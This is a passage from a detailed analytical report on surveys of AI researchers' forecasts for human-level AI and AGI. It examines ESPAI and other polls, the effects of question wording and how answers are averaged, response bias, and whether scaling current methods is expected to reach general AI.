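The objection is sound, and the poll is weak evidence that the Fellows were more skeptical than other researchers. Superintelligence is a more demanding goal than HLMI. Respondents to the 2016 ESPAI put HLMI in 2061 and gave a median chance of only 50% that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within 30 years. Most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. The quarter of Fellows who answered "never" are more striking, but Etzioni's categories do not show whether those who chose "more than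 25 years" had 2045 or 2200 in mind.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, surveyed about 300 experts in early 2017 for his study of technological unemployment. His definition of general AI was nearly the same as Müller and Bostrom's and easier to meet than ESPAI's. The median AI expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and the median robotics expert by 2065. The median dates for a 90% chance were 2109 and 2118, respectively.

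The conference authors Walsh surveyed in 2017 gave a late date even though he used an easier definition than ESPAI. This weakens the idea that ESPAI's harder definition explains the whole difference between its date of 2061 and Müller and Bostrom's 2040. The difference may come from the samples, since much of Müller and Bostrom's data came from people committed to general AI, while Walsh surveyed the wider field.

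In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences when AI could automate given shares of human work. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of current human tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068. People at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences, as similar groups had done in 2012.

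In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The team defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The main sample's forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060. The team also re-interviewed some respondents to the 2016 ESPAI.

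Researchers gave three different teams dates between 2060 and 2065 in surveys from 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022, so the flat stretch is unlikely to be an accident of the two ESPAI samples. But the dates are surprisingly close, given that Walsh and Zhang used easier definitions than ESPAI. Their respondents should have given earlier dates if they were equally optimistic and had read the definitions closely. Zhang's 2060 is also 17 years later than Gruetzemacher's 2043, although both concern roughly 90% of tasks. Many respondents may have answered from a general sense of when "human-level AI" would come, paying little attention to the exact definition.

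### Which researchers expect it sooner?

Researchers disagree widely in every round of the survey. The published graphs can obscure this because the band around the average curve became much narrower in 2023. That band shows how precisely the survey measures the average, and it narrowed because more people answered. Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 data, recommends shading the middle half of the individual forecasts instead, to show how far apart researchers are.

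Forecasts differ most clearly by where respondents studied. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2046, while those with degrees from North America gave it an even chance by 2090. This 44-year gap is more than twice as large as the total change in the average forecast since then. Researchers who had studied in Asia also gave significantly earlier dates than those who had studied in North America in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 their date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region the survey recorded, so the average depends noticeably on how many of them reply. None of the surveys explains the difference.

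Seniority seems to matter much less. In the 2023 data, Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field or citation count on HLMI dates. Each comparison used only a little over 200 people in four groups, so it could have missed a difference of several years. Still, the results don't support the idea that experienced researchers are more skeptical than newcomers.

The evidence on sector is less clear. Most personal characteristics that the 2023 survey team checked, including whether people worked in industry or academia, had no significant association with answers about HLMI. However, Portfolio.hu reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few staff of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues.

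Interviews suggest that company and academic researchers do hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others from universities. The academics were more skeptical that AI would improve itself explosively. The interviewees disagreed about timing, although 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. If company researchers also expect HLMI sooner, the 2042 date from 2024 is somewhat too late as an average for the whole field. But researchers can expect faster progress once AI does the research without expecting HLMI soon, and 25 interviews can't establish the size of the difference.

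AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 50% rated this argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% rated it likely or quite likely. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "about even chance". The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI also rose, from 50% to 60%. These changes are small compared with the change in the expected date of HLMI.

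### Researchers' dates since 2024

The December 2024 answers predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and no survey of comparable size has collected researchers' dates since. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers the later period. In spring 2026, its experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. But the panel uses a different definition and sample, so the difference between 2042 and 2050 doesn't mean that researchers have become more skeptical again.

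The Cybernews poll of October 2026 questioned only 103 researchers. According to Playtech, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This is far easier to meet than HLMI, because the system doesn't have to do every task or cost less than human workers. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031.

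Two-thirds of the 103 researchers Cybernews surveyed said AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Even if the sample were random, that share would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI, including papers without peer review, so its respondents may also differ from ESPAI's in ways the margin of error doesn't measure.

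The same poll included a question about superintelligence, defined as a system well beyond the best human experts across many intellectual fields. Only 12.7% of respondents thought it might take more than 25 years, while 5.9% said it already existed. In Etzioni's poll ten years earlier, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and nobody expected it within ten. Etzioni polled only AAAI Fellows, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

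## How much of the change among researchers is real?

Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers may have changed their minds, but a shift like this can also come from changes in the wording of a question, the method of combining answers, or who replies. A flaw present in every round makes the dates unreliable but does less harm to the comparison between rounds, because it pushes both dates in the same direction. Something about the survey has to change between rounds to create a false shift or hide a real one.

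### Every task or every occupation

The definitions of full automation of labor and high-level machine intelligence imply similar dates. But in 2023, the year by which researchers gave full automation of labor a 50% chance was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence, and in 2024 it was 56 years later. Grace and colleagues point out that if respondents took both questions to describe the same event, the gap is a *framing effect*, a difference in answers caused by how a question is worded. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking two different kinds of researcher.

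The two questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People who get the FAOL question first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go. So when they are asked about all occupations, they have just been thinking about the hardest case they could come up with. In 2023 their most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work.

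The assumption that science continues without major disruption can't by itself explain much of the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). Among the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50. For disruption alone to bring 50% down to 10%, researchers would have to think disruption about 80% likely.

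Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but even Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, and a researcher hurrying through a questionnaire could make the same mistake. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what causes the gap, and the researchers behind the 2024 round still find its size unclear, according to Portfolio. Finding the cause would require an experiment that changed one feature at a time, for instance by asking about all occupations without the warm-up questions.

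Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date moved 48 years, almost four times as far as the HLMI date, but the two waits fell by similar proportions. The wait for FAOL fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93, and the wait for HLMI fell by 37%. The falls were also similar in the following round, at 20% and 25%. Whether researchers give a date in the middle of this century or some time in the next depends largely on the wording of the question, but the wording made little difference to the percentage fall in these two intervals.

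From 2016 to 2022, researchers' forecasts moved in opposite directions depending on how the question was worded. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Few people answered the FAOL question, at most 97 in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so its results are weak evidence that researchers became more skeptical.

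Most readers probably don't see the later FAOL dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 survey and found that seven reported a date for general automation. Six gave only the HLMI result, and one gave both.

### Years or probabilities

Half of ESPAI's respondents get the *fixed probabilities* format, in which they supply years, and the other half get *fixed years*, in which they supply probabilities. The fixed years for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. For FAOL the last is 50 instead of 40, because AI Impacts made a mistake in 2016 and kept it to keep the rounds comparable.

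Adamczewski's report gives the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

| What respondents supplied | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In their own answers, the median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years in one question format and within 40 in the other. The 17-year gap in the processed results therefore comes from what people wrote, not from the analysts' curves. Other surveys have found the gap too. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), researchers surveyed in 2019 gave waits 57% shorter when they supplied years than when they supplied probabilities.

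The question format also affects answers to narrower questions. When AI Impacts asked about replacing retail salespeople, the median respondent who supplied probabilities gave an even chance by 2043. Among those who supplied years, about 85% gave an earlier year.

It isn't clear which format comes closer to what researchers believe. Many may have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Adamczewski similarly grants in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable.

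The difference between question formats can't have produced the shift between survey rounds, because AI Impacts split respondents about evenly between the formats each time. The 2023 HLMI analysis included 875 people who were given fixed probabilities and 837 who were given fixed years. AI Impacts also kept the wording of its main questions almost unchanged.

### From three answers to one date

Before fitting a curve to anyone's three answers, the analysts discard those that are incomplete or make no sense, such as a chance of HLMI that falls as time passes. This removed up to 8% of the answers about timing in 2023 and 4% in 2022. The gamma curve that they fit to each remaining set has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, and they choose the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

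[p₁ − G(t₁)]² + [p₂ − G(t₂)]² + [p₃ − G(t₃)]²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's three probabilities, t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the corresponding times in years, and G(t) is the height of the curve after t years. The analysts then average all the respondents' curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The analysts average probabilities because averaging the number of years people predict gives absurd results. In the 2023 survey, the mean predicted wait for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was about 457,000 years. The analysts had entered "never" as 100 million years, and four such answers among 875 are enough to produce that mean.

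The average curve can give a date quite different from the typical respondent's. The three people in this table are invented:

| Invented respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Fitted chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 10 | 18 | 99% |
| Ben | 15 | 45 | 105 | 31% |
| Chloe | 20 | 60 | 140 | 21% |

The average of the last column is about 50%, so the group's 50% year is 30 years away. The median of the three individual dates is Ben's, which is 45 years away. Ana pulls the group's date forward because she is almost certain, while Ben and Chloe spread their probability over more than a century.

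Suppose Ana had earlier given 10, 30 and 70 years, and the other two gave the same answers both times. The group's 50% year would then have been about 43 years away. Ana's change alone brings the group's date 13 years nearer, although the median individual date stays at 45 years. In a real survey, a minority of researchers who now expect general AI much sooner could have the same effect.

Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers and so helps to check whether a few of them caused the change. Among respondents who answered in years, the trimmed average wait for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. Slightly more than one year had passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved about 11 years earlier, with a range of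 roughly 6 to 16. A handful of extreme answers could not have caused this shift, because the test would have dropped them, but a large minority of respondents could have.

### A second analysis of the 2023 answers

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the publication of Adamczewski's full reanalysis of the 2023 data, with open-source code for repeating it. In the calculation, Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones, took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

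| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The FAOL date of 2110 comes from his own run of the original method. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The new curves made almost no difference to the totals, even though some of the old ones fitted badly. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when a gamma curve missed one point badly, that point was always the 10% or the 90% one, so the error in the 50% year was small.

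If we take the median instead of the mean, the invented respondents' combined forecast at 30 years is Ben's 31%, and it doesn't reach 50% until year 45. In the real data, both methods reach 50% in very similar years, but the median starts lower and later overtakes the mean, so it gives less probability to a very early or very late arrival. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because taking the median of the years gives the same result as taking the median of the probabilities.

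Nearly all of the 26-year gap between 2047 and 2073 therefore comes from combining the two questions. Someone who believes that HLMI and FAOL are the same event has a good case for averaging the answers, but because the answers are 69 years apart, the average may match hardly anyone's opinion. Adamczewski is only moderately confident about combining them. He argues that a single headline number will spread whatever the analysts do, and that offering two lets people pick the one they like.

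The choice of average also affects how much weight firm skeptics get. If one person gives a 10% chance and another gives 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person instead gives 0.1%, a chance ten times smaller, the mean hardly changes, falling to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which responds to such differences. It doesn't work on these data because so many individual curves are at practically 0% or 100%.

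Researchers disagreed most about FAOL. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group that considered it almost impossible by then and another that considered it almost certain. The 50% year falls between these groups, where few researchers' own expectations lie. The average curve for FAOL is also very flat. By the original method, it takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, compared with 16 years for HLMI, so the same change in probability moves the FAOL date nearly four times as far. Since 2022, the FAOL date has shifted by 48 years and the HLMI date by 13, which is about the same ratio. This suggests that researchers did not change their minds about occupations much more than they did about tasks.

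Adamczewski reanalyzed only the 2023 round, so his results concern the forecast dates and can't show whether the shift since 2022 would still appear under his method. Zhang and colleagues provide a small check on the 2016 round. They combined its answers by taking the median of the respondents' gamma-curve settings and got 2058 instead of 2061. That three-year difference is larger than the one-year change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys but much smaller than the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023.

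### New venues and missing researchers

AI Impacts widened its invitations from two venues to six in 2023, which could have created a false shift. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences with those who had not. The years by which the two groups gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance differed by a quarter of a year. The second group made up about 42% of the people who opened the survey, so adding them could have moved the combined date by only about a tenth of a year. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the groups were 6.3 years apart, which might account for two or three years of the 48-year change.

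Newcomers probably explain little of the change between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though many people enter the field and each survey draws on those who published in the previous year. The two surveys were only fourteen months apart, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most of the 2023 respondents must have been in the field already in 2022. Time in the field also had no significant effect on the dates respondents gave.

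The response rate is a more serious concern. It fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A lower rate leaves more room for *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. After the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those in Asia were 84% as likely.

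Of the differences in background, region of study matters most for dates, since researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If they had replied at the average rate, their share of the sample would have risen from about 39% to 46%, which would bring the 50% year forward by less than a year. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, that would account for only 11 years of the 13-year shift.

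Company researchers are harder to correct for. The 2023 comparison found no significant difference between industry and academia, but "industry" covers many employers, and staff at a few leading AI companies could hold different views without changing the overall result. The 2024 sample probably underrepresents these staff because their companies publish less and less at the six venues. If they expect HLMI sooner than others do and their share of the sample has been shrinking, the surveys understate the shift toward earlier dates.

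The imbalance had already appeared in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues invited authors from the same two conferences as the first ESPAI rounds. Their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had weaker citation records.

### Did people with strong opinions reply more often?

Critics of ESPAI have argued that people worried about AI are more likely to take part, while skeptics ignore the invitation or give up partway through. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

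She argues that a response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this size. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but from it she expected only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues recruited people in a similar way and got 4%. By these comparisons, ESPAI's response rate was good for a survey of its kind, but its sample could still be biased if the 85% who didn't respond hold different views.

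Grace's evidence about what people knew in advance is more useful. The invitation was vague enough that researchers had little reason to accept or refuse because of their opinions. About 15% of the people who looked at the 2023 questions left without answering any, after seeing at most the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace concedes that researchers who work on AI safety probably reply more often, and that a few people refuse on principle. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have refused on principle, but she considers that figure unlikely.

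Several of her strongest checks concern the danger of AI and are little help in judging forecasts of when it will arrive. She shows, for example, that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, 5%, as the whole sample. That is good evidence that worried people did not produce the 5% figure. But someone can expect AI to be dangerous in 2100 or harmless in 2030, so agreement about risk doesn't rule out a bias in dates. The FAQ's comparison of regions does concern dates, and it implies that a perfectly representative sample would expect HLMI slightly sooner. It is also reassuring that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would come, so committed forecasters were a small part of the sample.

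The FAQ also relies mostly on the 2023 round, but the 13-year shift depends equally on the 2022 figure, and only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey. If skeptics or enthusiasts had dropped out before the question about HLMI, that figure would be wrong. The number of usable answers suggests that they did not leave that early. The share of respondents who gave a usable forecast for HLMI was 62% in both years (461 of 738 in 2022 and 1,714 of 2,778 in 2023). For FAOL, it was 27% in 2022 and 28% in 2023.

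Researchers excited by recent progress may still have been keener to answer in 2023 than in the previous round, since ChatGPT had appeared in between and AI was constantly in the news. None of Grace's checks measures such a change between rounds. But to account for most of the shift, this change would have had to alter the mix of opinions among respondents a great deal while the response rate fell by only two percentage points.

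### The researchers who answered twice

Surveying the same people twice avoids most of these problems, because nobody can enter or leave the group between the two sets of answers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. These 49 people received the same definition of HLMI, in the same format, as in 2016. The year by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076.

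The researchers could not statistically distinguish the 14-year move toward skepticism from no change. The 49 people were only 14% of the original sample, and individual forecasts for HLMI differ by decades, so a few large revisions could move the whole result, as Ana's did among the invented respondents. Even with several hundred answers, the estimated change in ESPAI's average wait between 2022 and 2023 had a margin of error of about five years in either direction. The margin would be considerably wider with 49 people, although comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes some of the noise.

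The people who replied a second time may also have been unrepresentative. Only 14% of them had studied in Asia, where researchers tend to give earlier dates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. This imbalance alone can't make any individual's forecast move later, but the researchers who did not reply might have revised their views differently.

The larger sample that Zhang and colleagues surveyed at the same time gave a forecast of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents by the same method, and this difference was not significant either. The new sample judged an easier definition, which should have produced earlier dates, so the comparison could hide a small move toward skepticism. The 2019 evidence is consistent with little change in researchers' expectations since 2016, and gives no sign that their forecasts were already moving earlier. It provides no information about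 2023, and because AI Impacts drew a fresh sample for each round, nobody can track individual ESPAI respondents through the fourteen months in which the date moved most.

### What is left of the thirteen years

The shift toward an earlier date for HLMI holds up under every check the published data allow, but its exact size does not. Among people who gave years, the date moved about 11 years earlier even after the extreme answers were trimmed. Nobody has published the same test for people who gave probabilities, but other figures imply a minimum. In 2022 this group expected a longer wait than the combined forecast of 37 years, and in 2023 it expected a wait of 34 years. Allowing for the year between surveys, its date moved at least two years earlier. The true figure is probably much larger, because a small move in this group would make the combined shift of 13 years hard to explain.

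Answers to the other questions also make it less likely that the change came from a flaw in the sample or the arithmetic. If the people who replied in 2023 had been more optimistic in general, their dates would probably have been earlier for nearly everything. But the predicted dates for the 32 narrower tasks in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Among people who supplied years, the expected wait for machines that could replace truck drivers did not shrink, and the waits for folding laundry and assembling LEGO hardly changed, while the wait for a machine-written bestseller fell by six years and the wait for automating AI researchers by 22. The pattern isn't perfectly consistent, since the wait for a robot that can outrun people in a city race also fell by more than three years. Still, researchers seem to have revised some expectations and left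 others alone, as people do when they respond to particular events.

The five-year shift from 2023 to 2024 is less certain, because it is smaller and the response rate fell by a third between those rounds. But it continues in the same direction, and the 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies, which is more likely to have made the 2024 forecast too late than too early.

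The dates are much less reliable than the change in them. The same 2023 survey gives an even chance of machines outdoing people at all their work by 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the format, the question and the method of combining answers. The 13-year shift in researchers' expected date is smaller than the difference between the answers from the two halves of AI Impacts' respondents.

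## Do researchers think today's methods can reach general AI?

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys doubt that scaling up today's methods will be enough to reach general AI. In the best-known survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025), 76% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely. Yet in December 2024, ESPAI respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. The two results are compatible, because respondents forecasting when general AI will arrive can also allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

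### The AAAI survey

According to AAAI's summary of a survey of its wider community, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey had 475 participants. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, roughly 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. AAAI ran the survey alongside a report on the future of AI research, which covered AGI as one of 17 topics. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, convened the 24 experienced researchers who worked on the report from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

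Probably not all 475 respondents answered that question, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, the 76% comes from about 150 to 260 people. With 150 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, too small to put the majority in doubt. But people who volunteer for questions about AGI may have stronger opinions than those who skip them. AAAI warns of the same bias in its results on embodied AI.

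The wording is a bigger problem, because it leaves both "AGI" and "current AI approaches" vague. A respondent who took AGI to mean a machine that can do every job, including physical work such as plumbing, had more reason to answer "unlikely" than one who was thinking of office work. "Current approaches" could mean LLMs, neural networks in general, or everything researchers were using at the time, including programs that search and plan. The meaning of "scaling" is also unclear. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and one researcher might see them as a familiar method used at a larger scale, while another might see them as a new method.

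News reports interpreted the phrase differently. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models, while TechSpot said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. The narrower version follows from the original, since anyone who thinks that no current approach will scale to AGI must think the same of LLMs. The share who doubt LLMs in particular could therefore be higher than 76%. But someone who gives scaling a 30% chance of success could answer "unlikely" without considering LLMs a dead end.

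Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents thought one missing element might be symbolic AI, an older tradition of programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. AAAI asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 38.2% said a quarter or less. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the "vast majority" did not think neural networks alone could match human intelligence. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) puts that majority at 84%.

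These answers are hard to interpret. The question about symbolic techniques belonged to the reasoning topic, and 79% of the people who chose that topic considered it relevant to their own research, so they may overrate its methods. Respondents could also have taken half of a system to mean half of its code, half of its computing time or half of the contribution to its result. An LLM agent that writes a program and runs it already combines a neural network with symbolic computation, so a researcher could believe that symbolic techniques are essential and still think that the agents of 2026 are on the right track.

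Another candidate is experience of the physical world. The report's chapter on embodied AI, led by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, argues that a system can't learn to act for itself by passively taking in text or video. Of the respondents who chose this topic, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Yet the chapter also states that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents with human-level abilities, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks.

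### What language researchers thought in 2022

Doubt about scaling was already common before ChatGPT. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June of that year. They asked respondents what they believed and how they thought others in the field would answer.

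Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. They had expected 47% to agree. Support was low even though the claim covered only language processing and allowed the rest of the century. Reaching general AI by scaling would presumably have seemed even harder.

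The gap between 17% and 47% shows that respondents misjudged opinion in their own field. Many who doubted scaling must have thought their majority was much smaller than it was, or even that they were in a minority. Michael and colleagues call such mistakes "false sociological beliefs" and found others that exaggerated the field's commitment to building bigger models and measuring their scores. Researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues valued linguistic structure, interdisciplinary science and *inductive bias*, meaning assumptions built into a system that steer what it learns. They also overestimated the field's faith in benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models.

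The survey doesn't show where this impression came from. Publicity is one plausible source, since a laboratory that trains a record-breaking model attracts more attention than researchers who doubt the approach. Enthusiasts for scaling may also have been less likely to take part, in which case the guess of 47% was closer to the truth than it appears. Either way, a researcher's remark that everyone in the field believes in scaling, or that nobody does, is weak evidence of what the field believes.

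Those who doubted scaling did not agree on an alternative. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether solving NLP problems would require linguistic structure. Since about half thought it unnecessary and only 17% thought scaling would be enough, at least a third of respondents were unconvinced by scaling but did not think linguistic structure was required.

### Is general AI inevitable?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, which asked whether AGI is inevitable. A team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and collected responses from June 20 to July 22, 2024. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team deliberately left AGI undefined.

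The final dataset has 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team excluded those who had not ticked the consent box. They acknowledge that people who choose to answer such a survey are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so the results are weak evidence of views at the leading AI companies.

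A researcher could agree that AGI is inevitable but expect it in 2150, from techniques that do not exist yet. The 24% who disagreed probably include many people who believe that AGI can be built, since someone might disagree because they think that governments could prevent it or that society could decide against building it. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only 3.9% thought AGI could not be built.

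The AAAI survey began in the same period, so the two results give a rough idea of how many researchers believe in AGI but doubt scaling. If the same people had answered both surveys, at least 27% would have thought both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it (51% plus 76%, minus 100%). The samples were different, so this is only an illustration, but the overlap would still be substantial if either result changed slightly.

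When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most, 10% of those who did not consider AGI inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. People who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI for treating researchers as experts with a special ability to predict the future. They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, such as AAAI's. Sarma and colleagues also point out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Researchers probably know more about the weaknesses of current systems than about events in 2047. But judging whether scaling will be enough also requires a prediction, since it involves systems larger than any that exist. Nobody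 has a track record on that question either, although researchers can check their views against each new, larger model.

### The Cybernews poll

In an online poll from October 1 to 9, 2026, Cybernews asked directly whether AGI needs a new discovery. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be sufficient, and 19.4% thought they were sufficient. Unlike AAAI and O'Donovan's team, Cybernews defined AGI.

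These percentages are very imprecise because so few people responded. The 52.4% represents 54 people, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be from about 43% to 62%, so the poll doesn't show that most researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough. For the share who thought AGI already existed (23 people), the range is about 14% to 30%.

Comparing answers from the same people is more informative. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough, 17 percentage points more than thought so for AGI. So a sizable group thought that current methods could or might reach AGI but would not go far beyond the best human experts. Opinions about methods, like opinions about dates, depend on how demanding the goal is. This may be one reason doubt was more common in AAAI's survey, where respondents could decide for themselves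 how demanding AGI is.

At least 19 of the 103 respondents doubted that today's methods could reach AGI but still gave an early date for it. They probably didn't think AGI already existed, since it would be odd to say that it exists but still needs a breakthrough. If none of the 23 people who thought AGI already existed said it needed a breakthrough, then at least 19 of the 45 who expected AGI within the next five years also expected a breakthrough in that time.

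### How can AGI be near if the methods are wrong?

A forecast for AGI adds up at least two possibilities, that current methods are enough and that somebody finds better ones in time. Take an invented researcher who gives scaling a 20% chance of being enough. If it is enough, she is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within 20 years. If it isn't, she sees a 3% chance each year that someone will find the missing method and make it work, which adds up to about 46% over 20 years. Her overall probability is:

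0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.46 ≈ 0.55

In the AAAI survey, she would say that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI, and in ESPAI she would say that AGI will more likely than not arrive within 20 years. Two-thirds of that probability comes from methods that do not exist yet. If she thought the yearly chance of finding the missing method was 1%, the probability of AGI within 20 years would fall to about 33%. Her forecast therefore depends more on how quickly she expects new ideas than on whether she trusts scaling.

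The field's recent history gives some reason to expect new ideas fairly often. Between 2012 and 2024, researchers adopted deep learning, then large language models, then reasoning models. Someone who said in 2012 that existing methods were insufficient would have been right, but would have been mistaken to infer that progress would be slow. But none of these changes was guaranteed to come when it did, and the missing idea might be harder to find than the earlier ones.

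Current systems might also help find the missing method. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers described AI gradually taking over programming and then research. One scientist at a leading AI company thought a model that is very good at coding is almost good enough to do machine learning research. On this view, an LLM that could never become general AI could still speed up the search for a system that can. Field and colleagues sought out people who had worked on the subject or thought deeply about it, so the interviews can't show how common this view is among researchers. But according to Playtech, 26.2% in the Cybernews poll thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, and another 21.4% expected this within two years.

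In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom found no clear relation between opinions about method and opinions about timing. No later survey described here has published a similar comparison, though it would need only two questions in the same questionnaire.

### Has doubt about current methods grown?

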